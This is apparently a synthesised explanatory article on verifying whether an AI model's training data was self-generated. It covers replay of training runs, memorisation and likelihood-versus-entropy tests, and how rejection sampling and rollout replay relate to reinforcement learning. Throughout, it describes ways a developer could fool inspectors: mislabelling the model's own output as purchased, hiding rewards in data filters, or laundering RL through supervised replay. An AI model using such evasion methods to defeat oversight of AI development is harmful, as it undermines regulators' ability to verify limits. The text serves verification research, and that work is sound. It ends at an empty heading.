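# Testing whether training data was generated by the model being trained

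## The verifier's problem

A developer may train a language model on books and web pages, on the output of other models, or on answers that the model itself produced a few minutes earlier, as happens in reinforcement learning. An outside inspector may need to know which of these the developer used, because some proposals for regulating AI would limit or count particular kinds of training. The inspector can ask the developer, and can also score each piece of training data with a copy of the model saved just before training on that piece, to check whether the piece is typical of that copy's output.

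In a hypothetical case, a developer declares that it trained its model only on external data, meaning text from any source other than the model itself. Research on verification calls the developer the Prover and the inspector the Verifier. The Prover hands over a committed record of the training run, which contains the data in the order it was used, the training code, and copies of the model saved along the way. "Committed" means that the Prover has already published a cryptographic hash of these files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, so it cannot substitute a cleaner data set for the inspection. In the data from halfway through the run, the Verifier finds several thousand worked solutions to programming exercises, in a file labeled as bought from a tutoring company. The solutions are competent and rather uniform. People may have written them, or the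 model may have generated them shortly before it trained on them.

### Tokens, likelihood and training

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same probabilities can be used to score an existing text. The likelihood of the text under the model is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it.

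Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a text. The text's likelihood is the product of these, 0.01. Over thousands of tokens such products become unmanageably small, so researchers use each token's surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. Here the surprisals are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, an average of about 1.54 nats per token. A lower average means the text is easier for the model to predict.

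The numbers inside a model that determine its probabilities are its weights. Training changes them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it (the loss), and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W_i$ is the weights after step $i$, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss on the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The usual loss for a language model is the average surprisal, so training on a text makes that text more likely under the model. A checkpoint is a full copy of the weights at one moment, and developers routinely save them during large runs.

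In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run. It attempts a task, such as a programming exercise, and produces a complete answer, or rollout. A program or another model grades the rollout, and the next update makes well-graded rollouts more likely and badly graded ones less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts. Rollouts normally come from the current model or a slightly earlier version, so the last checkpoint the developer saved before training on a rollout, called its preceding checkpoint, closely resembles the model that generated it.

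### Replaying a training run

The idea of checking a training record by repeating parts of it comes from work on proving who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was meant to let the owner of a stolen model show that it had done the training, and to help developers who farm out training to workers they do not trust. For every step, the Prover logs which data points were in the batch, a hash of those data points, and settings such as the learning rate. It also saves the weights every $k$ steps. After training, it encrypts the log so that only the Verifier can read it, and signs it. It can also publish the signature with a timestamp, so that a thief cannot copy the proof and claim to have had it first. Most of the overhead is storage, and developers save checkpoints anyway.

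The check then runs as follows.

1. The Verifier examines the starting weights. If the Prover claims a random start, the Verifier tests, layer by layer, whether the weights fit the random distribution that the Prover named. If the run began from an earlier model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. The Verifier measures the distance between neighbouring checkpoints and ranks these jumps by size within each epoch, that is, each full pass through the data.
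3. For the largest jumps, up to a fixed number per epoch, the Verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, fetches the batches in the log, compares them with their hashes, and carries out the same $k$ steps again.
4. The Verifier compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint in the record and accepts the segment if the distance is below a tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because the same computation gives slightly different results on different chips. As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggest setting it at the average size of a few updates from the training run. Their Verifier replays the largest jumps because honest updates tend to be small, and a forger's shortcuts should show most clearly where the weights moved furthest. Replaying only these jumps can save a lot of computation. In a hypothetical run with 1,000 steps per epoch and a checkpoint every 100 steps, a Verifier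 that replays one of the intervals between checkpoints in each epoch repeats a tenth of the training.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record by running the training process backwards would take at least as much work as honest training. That guarantee suits an ownership dispute, where a thief has little reason to pay for a second run. It suits an inspection less well, because a developer that wants to hide what it trained on has already paid for the run, knows its true history, and may be willing to pay again for a convincing false one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address this harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. They also point to published attacks that evade Jia and colleagues' scheme.

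### The memorisation test

In the protocol of Choi and colleagues, the Verifier receives a transcript with the ordered data, the settings needed to reproduce the run, and the checkpoints. Replay remains the most reliable check on a suspicious segment. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the replayed and the reported weights by the distance that the weights moved during the segment, so the same discrepancy counts for more when the weights moved less. But a Verifier can replay only a few segments, so a Prover might invent some of the checkpoints and hope that the Verifier doesn't replay those segments.

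To cover every segment cheaply, Choi and colleagues use the tendency of models to overfit, for a time, to what they have just seen. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$ they define the memorisation score

$$M(d, W) = \text{mean loss of } W \text{ on held-out texts} - \text{loss of } W \text{ on } d$$

where the held-out texts come from the same data set but took no part in training. A positive score means that the model predicts $d$ better than comparable texts it has never met. The Verifier samples a few texts from a segment and computes their scores at the checkpoints before and after it. If the model trained on them there, the score should jump between the two and then fade slowly.

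Choi and colleagues looked for this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the texts in each segment scored highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern also appeared in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models whose makers released the exact order of the training data, and it was clearer at one billion parameters than at 70 million. The pattern weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. These models are small by current standards, and Choi and colleagues call their evidence suggestive.

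The Verifier can use the same scores to detect a Prover that skipped part of the data it claims to have used. The Verifier measures how much each held-out text's score changed across the segment and finds the cutoff for the lowest tenth of these changes. Few texts that the model trained on should fall below this cutoff. If, hypothetically, 4% of the declared texts do, the Prover can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment (4% divided by 10%). A high upper bound does not prove cheating, so the Verifier uses it to choose segments for replay.

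The reported overhead is "as little as 1.3%" of the original run's computation. The Verifier samples 1% of the data points in each segment and scores them at the checkpoints on either side. It also scores equally large samples of held-out texts and of training texts from elsewhere in the run, which makes four loss computations for every sampled point. Choi and colleagues assume that computing a loss takes a third as much computation as a training step on the same text, which gives 4 × 0.01 ÷ 3, or about 1.3%. This doesn't include replay. Their own run had 18 segments, so replaying one would add 5.6%.

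A Prover might also train on additional data and leave it out of the record. The memorisation test cannot detect this, since the Verifier has no copy of the missing texts to score, but replaying the training can. When Choi and colleagues enlarged a single segment by 50% with web text, or by only 5% with code from GitHub, the replayed weights differed visibly from the reported ones. A modest addition confined to a few segments could still go undetected, because the Verifier might never replay those segments.

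### What replay leaves open

Suppose the Prover in the invented case did generate the programming solutions with its own model, saved them under the tutoring company's name and trained on them. Every hash would match, replay would land within the tolerance, and the memorisation scores would jump at the right checkpoint. These results would all be correct, because the model did learn from exactly those texts. The update rule uses the weights and tokens, but not where the tokens came from. If the Prover generated the solutions on separate machines, the training code may not show this either.

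Replay even gives a dishonest Prover a reason to keep self-generated text in the record under a false label. Omitting the text is risky because the declared data would then fail to reproduce the weights, while a false label would not affect the replayed result.

One part of the protocol of Choi and colleagues bears on the data's origin, though they designed it to stop a Prover from constructing a second, false data set that leads to the same final weights. The Prover must compute a random seed from a hash of the whole data set. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single bit of the data scrambles the order. A run that passes this check cannot contain text from its own later checkpoints, because the data set had to be complete before the run could start. But Choi and colleagues extend the scheme to data that arrives in large instalments, each with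 its own seed, and in that case a Prover could use the model trained on one instalment to generate the next. A developer could likewise use a finished model to generate data before training it further. Choi and colleagues state that the protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, as "the data is unknown in advance".

The likelihood test checks whether the model generated a given text. The Verifier samples a text from the record, loads the checkpoint that preceded it, and computes the probability that this checkpoint gave to each token. It then compares the text's average surprisal with the entropy of the checkpoint's predictions, which is the average surprisal they imply for text drawn from the checkpoint. If the two are close, the text is typical of what the model generates, which is evidence that the model generated it. If the text is much more surprising than the entropy implies,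 it is unlikely to be an unaltered sample from the model. The test adds little computation to the memorisation test, which already requires each sampled text's loss at the preceding checkpoint. For a language model, that loss is the average surprisal, and the same pass through the model yields the entropy. Choi and colleagues subtract this earlier loss from a later one to see whether the model learned the text, whereas the likelihood test uses the earlier loss to assess where the text came from.

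### Who would want the answer

The demand for such tests comes mainly from proposals to verify limits on AI development, whether a government imposes them on its own companies or rival states agree on them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sketched a system in which AI chips record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. The Prover must then supply a training transcript that accounts for each hash, and inspectors check the transcript on a cluster that both sides trust. Shavit lists "the fraction of steps trained via reinforcement learning" among the properties a Verifier could establish this way. One of his example rules caps a model's benchmark performance if its developer used more than a set amount of computation on reinforcement learning for code. He treats the fraction of reinforcement learning steps as a setting of the run that the Prover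 reports. A Prover that files its own model's output as purchased text would report too low a fraction.

Shavit also faces the problem that reinforcement learning data does not exist in advance. He proposes that the Prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, but says it is not obvious how to extend this to online reinforcement learning. He also observes that the Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing what the Verifier will do with it, so the Verifier can keep some of its methods secret, as he says the International Atomic Energy Agency does. This favours testing the record afterwards, and it helps a likelihood test in particular, because a Prover that expects the test can edit its data to defeat it.

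*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check that could work between states, called partial re-running, in which a data centre operator reports enough about a job for a mutually trusted data centre to repeat it. According to the report, the trusted data centre could also confirm other properties of the job and release only the answer. A likelihood test would fit this arrangement, because it needs the full weights and data but can produce a single verdict.

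Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish verifying that a Prover did the training it declared from verifying that the declared training has the properties a rule requires. Replay helps with the first task, and testing where the data came from helps with the second. Their table of hypothetical rules covers safety tests, halts in development, disclosure and military limits, among others, but has no entry for reinforcement learning or model-generated data. They consider only large-scale violations, so verifying a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data is within their scope, but verifying it for every text may not be. Their list of unsolved research problems includes tests for data and code that a Prover has designed to fool partial replay.

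The proposal closest to the likelihood test comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on AI research under such a halt. In one, inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. In another, they review the training data, and Scher suggests that if an agreement limits synthetic data, they could check the training data with detectors of AI-generated text. He says this would depend on methods like those of Choi and colleagues for establishing that the data is genuine, which he thinks need more research first. He mentions reinforcement learning in passing, naming the environments in which models practise as a kind of data that states might want to keep from spreading.

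Scher also considers a rule on which models a developer may use to generate synthetic data. Inspectors could not enforce that rule with a general detector, which at best shows that some machine produced a text. They would have to link the text to a particular model, as the likelihood test tries to do for the model in training. Scher reports no experiment on this. The main experiments of Choi and colleagues used web text and public collections, and did not try to tell self-generated training data from external data.

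## Self-generated data and reinforcement learning

Even if the likelihood test shows that the model in training generated the solutions in the tutoring company's file, the Verifier does not yet know whether the Prover used reinforcement learning. Developers can train a model on its own output without any reward, and they can also use rewards to train a model on text that people wrote. In practice, self-generated data and rewards often go together, and a Prover can remove the visible signs of a reward without changing what the model learns.

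### On-policy, off-policy and offline data

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. A language model is a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The target policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained, with current weights $\theta$. The behaviour policy, $\mu$, is the source of the responses in the training data. It may be the same model, another model or a person.

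Learning is on-policy when $\mu = \pi_\theta$, meaning that the current model generated the data it learns from, and off-policy when any other policy generated the data. Many off-policy methods keep collecting new data during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use "offline" only for training on a fixed data set collected beforehand.

Strictly speaking, few samples are "on-policy", because each update to $\theta$ makes every existing rollout slightly out of date. Large systems accept some delay between generation and training. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that runs the two at the same time on separate chips. It tags each rollout with the version of the weights that generated it, stores each token's probability at generation, and limits a rollout's age to one training step. It then weights each token by the ratio of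 its current probability to its stored one. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) describes this correction, importance sampling, as the standard way to handle off-policy data. *Li²SAO* (2026) studies a system that pauses unfinished rollouts while it updates the weights and then finishes them with the new weights, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the model. All these rollouts count as self-generated for the likelihood test if the Prover saved checkpoints often enough that one is close to the versions that generated the text.

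In language model research, offline data may also come from the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "offline sampling" when the responses come from the model as it stood before the current stage of training. Such data is on-policy at the first update and becomes more outdated with each later one. The Verifier also cannot conclude that training was offline because the record is a fixed data set, since every committed record is fixed by the time of the inspection.

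The origin of the data and the use of a reward can therefore combine in four ways.

| | A reward affected the training | No reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-generated** | Rollouts in ordinary reinforcement learning; the model's own answers, filtered for correctness | The model's own paraphrases, used as extra text |
| **External** | Human demonstrations weighted by a score; another model's answers, filtered for correctness | Books, web pages, purchased solutions |

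The likelihood test distinguishes between the rows of this table, while a rule on reinforcement learning mainly concerns the left-hand column. A Verifier applying such a rule would normally look for the reward in the training code, but the reward may not be there.

### Moving the reward into the filter

Suppose a program grades each response and gives a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Reinforcement learning then tries to raise the probability that the model answers correctly, which is

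$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

To find the direction in which to move the weights, the developer needs the gradient of this sum. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, it equals

$$\nabla p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is an average over the model's own responses, so the developer can estimate it by sampling. If the model generates $N$ responses and $K$ of them are correct, the estimate is

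$$g_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{correct } i} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the basic policy gradient, which researchers call REINFORCE. The incorrect responses drop out because their reward is zero. Now suppose that the developer instead deletes the incorrect responses and trains on the remaining $K$ with the usual language-model loss, as in ordinary supervised training. That update moves the weights in the direction

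$$g_{\text{sup}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{correct } i} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The two differ only by the factor $K/N$, the acceptance rate of the filter. In a hypothetical batch of 16 responses with 4 correct ones, the supervised update is four times as large, so dividing its learning rate by four gives exactly the same weights. The same holds for a batch with many prompts, as long as the supervised loss averages over all the accepted responses together.

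Suppose the developer averages the gradient over the successful responses to each prompt separately. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average for a prompt $x$ is the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's success rate on that prompt. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time counts fifty times as much, relative to the basic policy gradient, as one it solves half the time. The developer is still optimising the model's success rate, but on a logarithmic scale.

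The equality depends on the responses coming from the model's current weights. A developer that takes several steps on the same batch is soon training on samples from slightly older weights. Practical algorithms also use the failures. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by Shao and colleagues, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the batch with 4 correct responses out of 16, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected direction for a prompt, because $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. An inspector could recognise the negative weights in the training code.

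Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that even GRPO with 0/1 rewards reduces to repeated supervised training on filtered samples. Their argument drops GRPO's penalty for straying from a reference model and assumes that its limits on update size are inactive. Their supervised version performed comparably to GRPO on grade-school mathematics and a number puzzle, but it also trains on the failures, with negative weights, so it is supervised only in a loose sense. The simpler method of discarding the failures altogether is a bigger problem for an inspection.

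A Prover can exploit it by generating and grading responses on one set of machines, saving the correct ones to a file, and passing the file to a training job that uses only the standard loss. An honest developer may work this way too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this procedure, called rejection sampling, as one of the most widely used and least documented methods for training on preferences, and says it uses "the same loss function as instruction tuning". It lists OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the models whose developers used it.

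### STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In the best-known early example, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They showed the model a few worked examples, had it generate reasoning and an answer for each training question, and trained it on the responses with the right answer. Then they repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the trained model reached 72.5% accuracy, about as good as a model thirty times larger trained directly on the answers.

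Zelikman and colleagues noted the link to reinforcement learning. They took the gradient of the expected reward, as above, and pointed out that the 0/1 reward has the same effect as their filter. They also listed two ways their method differed from a true policy gradient. The model generated its responses greedily, always choosing the most probable token, and the researchers took several training steps on each batch.

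STaR differs from online reinforcement learning in two ways that affect how a Verifier should test its data. First, after each round, Zelikman and colleagues discarded the trained model and started again from the original GPT-J, training it on the new data. A sample first used in round five was therefore generated by the model trained in round four, but the checkpoint just before its first use is the original GPT-J. A Verifier would have to score the sample under both. Second, when the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint from the prompt before training. The recorded prompt is then not the one the model responded to, so some of the tokens may look improbable even under the right checkpoint.

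Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called the one-round version rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They trained Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had each model generate 100 solutions per problem. They removed solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 53 of the 100 solutions were correct on average, and about 5 remained after filtering. Training the original model on these and the human solutions raised its accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Filtering out this much of the generated text affects the likelihoods considerably, as discussed later.

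Yuan and colleagues then pooled the solutions of four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which gave about 13 distinct solutions per problem, and later added those of a 33-billion-parameter model. Training on pooled solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%. Much of its training data came from other models, but the same filter had selected all of it. In such a data set, a test for samples from the model being trained would find only part of the text that a reward had shaped.

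Training on a filtered data set is algebraically equivalent to reinforcement learning for a single update, but experiments suggest that the two can diverge over a whole run. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same prompts and grader for both methods. The rejection-sampling data came from a single round of 192 responses per prompt from the starting model, and Chaudhry reported the best of nine training configurations. With 73 prompts that the starting model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% on held-out problems, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 66.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 67.3%. Running three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with new samples from the latest model in the second and third, raised its score to 70.1% and closed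 about 30% of the gap with GRPO.

GRPO drew new samples at each of its 300 steps and also learned from failures, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Chaudhry tested one task and one base model, with three seeds per method. Shao and colleagues found a similar order on mathematics with a smaller model. GRPO did best, and filtering fresh samples from the current model beat filtering old samples from the starting model, so the age of the samples matters. If every batch in a record fits the checkpoint just before it, the Prover probably ran something close to online reinforcement learning. Samples that all fit the starting model suggest a single round of filtering, with a much smaller effect.

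### Hard cases

A developer might train a model on its own output for a harmless purpose, such as rewriting old documents in plain language or converting tables into a standard format. If the developer records the prompts and doesn't alter the text, the likelihood test should correctly report that the model generated it. Whether this also counts as reinforcement learning depends on which samples the developer discarded. The average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero, so training on samples the model has just generated, without selecting among them, has no effect on average and only adds random noise. When training on self-generated data improves a model, something must have changed between generation and training, such as which samples were kept, the prompt, or the weights.

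Filtering data for format also acts as a reward. Chaudhry used a version of GRPO that rewarded the model for stating an explicit answer, right or wrong. The share of correct answers among the model's random samples rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, mostly, it seems, because more responses ended with a readable answer, while accuracy with greedy generation fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the filter selected for. Data that the developer did not grade, or filtered only for format, should count as self-generated and be exempt from a limit on reinforcement learning. To claim the exemption, the Prover should have to commit the generating script and the rejected samples along with the data, since the remaining text alone does not show how it was selected.

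**On-policy distillation.** In distillation a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model, usually a stronger one. In the off-policy version the teacher generates the text and the student trains on it. In the on-policy version the student generates the text, and the teacher then scores it. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common implementation compares the two models only on the tokens that the student sampled. The standard objective is a KL divergence, the average difference between the student's and the teacher's log probabilities over the student's own text:

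$$\text{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\!\left[\log \pi_S(y) - \log \pi_T(y)\right]$$

Minimising it rewards the student for text to which the teacher assigns high probability. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the gradient has the form of a policy gradient. The method therefore has the two features that define online reinforcement learning: the model's own samples and a score for each. A rule aimed at learning by trial and error should cover this method. The training code would normally reveal its use, because the loss requires the teacher's probabilities.

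A rule that covered only on-policy distillation would be easy to avoid. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the on-policy and off-policy versions experimentally, changing only which model generates the text. The teachers in that study had been trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so the off-policy students learned from the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning without training on any of their own. The teacher can also be a copy of the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which such a copy rescores the student's attempts after receiving extra information, such as a demonstration or feedback on the attempt. These methods use no outside model or explicit reward, but feedback that reports whether the attempt succeeded serves as a reward, so training with it should count as reinforcement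 learning.

**Agent transcripts.** When a model uses tools, its rollout alternates between tokens the model generated and output from a search engine, a file system or a test program. Only the model's tokens carry evidence about which model generated the rollout, so the Verifier should score only those. The tool output must stay in the context, because the model conditioned on it when generating the tokens that followed.

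In an example with invented numbers, a transcript has 300 tokens from the model and 700 from web pages. Average surprisal and average entropy are both 0.4 nats on the model's tokens. On the web pages, surprisal averages 2.5 nats and entropy 1.8, a difference of 0.7. If the Verifier scores the whole transcript, the average difference is 0.49 nats, and it would wrongly conclude that the rollout was external. If it scores only the model's 300 tokens, the difference is zero.

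The scoring thus depends on labels in the record that mark which tokens the model generated. A Prover could label the model's reasoning as tool output to exempt it from scoring, so the Verifier should check the labels against the format of the tool calls and repeat some of the calls whose results should not have changed. Self-generated data can look ordinary in a training file. For example, *EvolveSearch* (2025) collected a search agent's rollouts during reinforcement learning, kept those with high rewards, preferred those with many tool calls, and trained the base model on them with supervised fine-tuning. This should count as reinforcement learning, since rewards were used to select the data.

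**Human demonstrations with rewards.** A developer can record people solving tasks, score each recording, and weight the training by the score. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes this as one objective, in which each example $\tau$ from a source $\mu$ has a positive reward $R(\tau)$:

$$J = \sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\, R(\tau) \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Ordinary supervised training is the special case in which every reward equals 1 and $\mu$ does not depend on the model. If $\mu$ is the model itself, the objective covers STaR and related methods. If the data are human demonstrations, the objective is offline reinforcement learning, and the likelihood test should correctly report external data. The test does not detect rewards, so the Verifier has to read the code to find them. The code will not show them either if the Prover uses the scores only to delete examples below a cut-off.

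The test also misses answers generated by another model. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a common variant of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which a teacher such as GPT-4 generates several answers to each question and the developer keeps the correct ones. The filter is the same as in STaR, but it selects from the teacher's behaviour and does not estimate how to raise the student's own success rate. A rule against reinforcement learning on the trained model could reasonably exclude this method. A rule that also aims to limit the spread of abilities gained through reinforcement learning would have to cover it, and a recent study of archived rollouts shows that such a rule would have much more to address.

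### Replaying an archive of rollouts

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's gain from reinforcement learning can be recovered from the text it generated during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model, for 1,000 steps of online reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics problems. At each step the model produced 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, and they saved all 4,096 in order. They used the algorithm of Tajwar and colleagues, which subtracts an average from 0/1 rewards.

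Sheng and colleagues first tried to repeat the original updates on the saved rollouts, using the same starting model, rewards and settings. This would have reproduced the run if the updates were perfectly deterministic. Instead, accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, rose briefly and then fell to almost zero by step 100. Importance sampling delayed the failure until about step 600. They attribute the collapse to the subtracted average. Its effect cancels out while the replayed model matches the one that generated the rollouts, but once the two differ slightly, it pushes the replayed model further away at every step.

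If the checkpoints are too far apart, an honest record of reinforcement learning may fail the replay check that Jia et al. and Choi et al. proposed, because small numerical differences between chips can grow over the replayed steps. Frequent checkpoints would help, because the Verifier starts again from the Prover's own weights at each one.

Sheng and colleagues then replaced the reinforcement learning updates with ordinary supervised ones. They started from the same base model and took one supervised step on each saved batch, in the original order, treating correct and incorrect responses alike and using no rewards. The student model followed the online model's learning curve closely. The researchers measured the gap in pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, and averaged it over values of $k$ from 1 to 32. All figures in the table are percentage points.

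| Benchmark | Average gap during training | Final gap: untrained model | Final gap: all batches replayed | Final gap: last batch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.4 | – |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.6 | 71.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The logic puzzles are the most convincing case because the online model gained so much on them. The 1.1-point gap on AIME25 is less convincing, since a student that never trained would have had an average gap of only 2.5 points.

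The method works because the supervised step pulls the student toward whichever model generated the batch, and each batch came from a slightly better model than the one before. If each step fitted its batch perfectly, the student would always be one step behind the online model. It would learn nothing on average from the first batch, since it starts out identical to the model that generated it. The order of the batches matters for the same reason. When Sheng and colleagues reversed it, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to about 70% in the first 100 steps, then fell back to 57% as the student trained on older and older rollouts.

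The history was mostly unnecessary for reaching the final result. The last column of the table comes from a base model that trained repeatedly on the last step's batch of 4,096 rollouts, 0.1% of the archive. The last batch was not always enough. A smaller model with 360 million parameters needed the last 50 batches on grade-school mathematics to come within a point of the online result. On a maze task, the last batch alone gave a success rate of 15.7%, against 25.2% online, though the last ten came close. The language models had at most 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to the largest models. The recovery also held when GRPO or another common algorithm had generated the archive.

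A Prover could run reinforcement learning privately, save the rollouts, train a second copy of the base model on them in order, and submit only the record of this second run. The record would contain a supervised loss but no rewards or generation. The likelihood test should still work, because before training on each batch the second copy is close to the model that generated that batch. Sheng and colleagues found that, on grade-school mathematics, the average KL divergence per token between the two stayed small throughout. The Verifier would conclude that the text is typical of the model in training, which is the useful answer even though a different run produced the text.

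If the Prover keeps only the last batch, testing is harder because the checkpoint before the first use of these rollouts is the untrained base model, while the rollouts came from a model that had changed over a thousand steps. The result would depend on how much those steps had changed the model's probabilities, which benchmark scores do not measure. The Verifier must also avoid the later checkpoints, because training on the same rollouts hundreds of times makes them probable regardless of which model generated them.

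### Learning from another model's rollouts

Sheng and colleagues also trained one copy of the base model on mathematics and another on the logic puzzles, then trained a third copy on only the final batch from each run, alternating between the two. The third copy, which had generated none of this text, solved 70.8% of the MATH-500 problems in a single attempt, the same as the mathematics specialist, and 68.3% of the puzzles, compared with the puzzle specialist's 69.7%.

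They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on rollouts from the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500 and on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, it did about as well as the same small model trained on fresh samples from the larger model's final version. This held even when they used only the last saved batch of rollouts. On two harder sets of competition problems, the small model fell short when it was trained on only the last batch and given many attempts, but not when it was trained on the full archive.

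The small model is the clearest failure for a test that scores data only under the trainee's own checkpoints. The Prover could submit a record of the small model's training that shows a supervised loss and attributes the large model's text to a tutoring company. The test should correctly classify the text as external to the trainee, even though reinforcement learning produced the abilities that the text passes on. To catch this, the Verifier has to ask for the checkpoints of every other model the Prover has trained and score the data under those as well. The Prover could withhold the large model, but the original run used many chips, and under a system like Shavit's the Prover would have to account for that run too. If the rollouts came from a model outside any such system, the Verifier has no checkpoint to score them with and can only test whether some machine generated the text.

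## The basic test: surprisal against entropy

The simplest test of the tutoring company's file would be to compute each solution's average surprisal under the preceding checkpoint and call the solution self-generated if the average is low. A model gives high probability to its own output, but it can also give high probability to text it learned from someone else, so a low average does not distinguish the two. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) points out that variants of this rule are used both in popular detectors of machine-written text and in tests for whether a model trained on a given text.

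Average surprisal depends mostly on how predictable the text is, whoever wrote it. Suppose a standard sorting routine written by a person averages 0.2 nats per token, because most of its keywords, brackets and variable names follow from what came before, while a short story generated by the model averages 2 nats. Any threshold high enough to flag the story as the model's also flags the sorting routine. The problem is worst for factual prose. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) found that, on passages in the style of Wikipedia, a likelihood threshold caught at most 5% of a model's own texts at a false alarm rate of 1%, while the entropy test described below caught between 72% and 96%.

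A text can also be too probable to be a sample. Mudireddy and colleagues give the example of a tiny model with two tokens, which repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to the other. The most probable text of any length never switches, and its average surprisal is 0.11 nats per token. But the model would generate 200 tokens without a switch less than once in a billion attempts. It normally produces texts with about 20 switches, because there are so many such texts, even though each one is much less probable than the unbroken run. Their average surprisal is close to 0.33 nats per token.

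The same problem occurs with images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) discusses a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, although it never generated anything like them. The paper proposed comparing an input's likelihood with the model's entropy. Language models have the same problem with famous books. When Mudireddy and colleagues scored a passage of *Alice in Wonderland* with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the model predicted almost every token with near certainty, presumably because it had memorised the book. A likelihood threshold would therefore wrongly classify the passage as the model's own output.

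### The entropy gap

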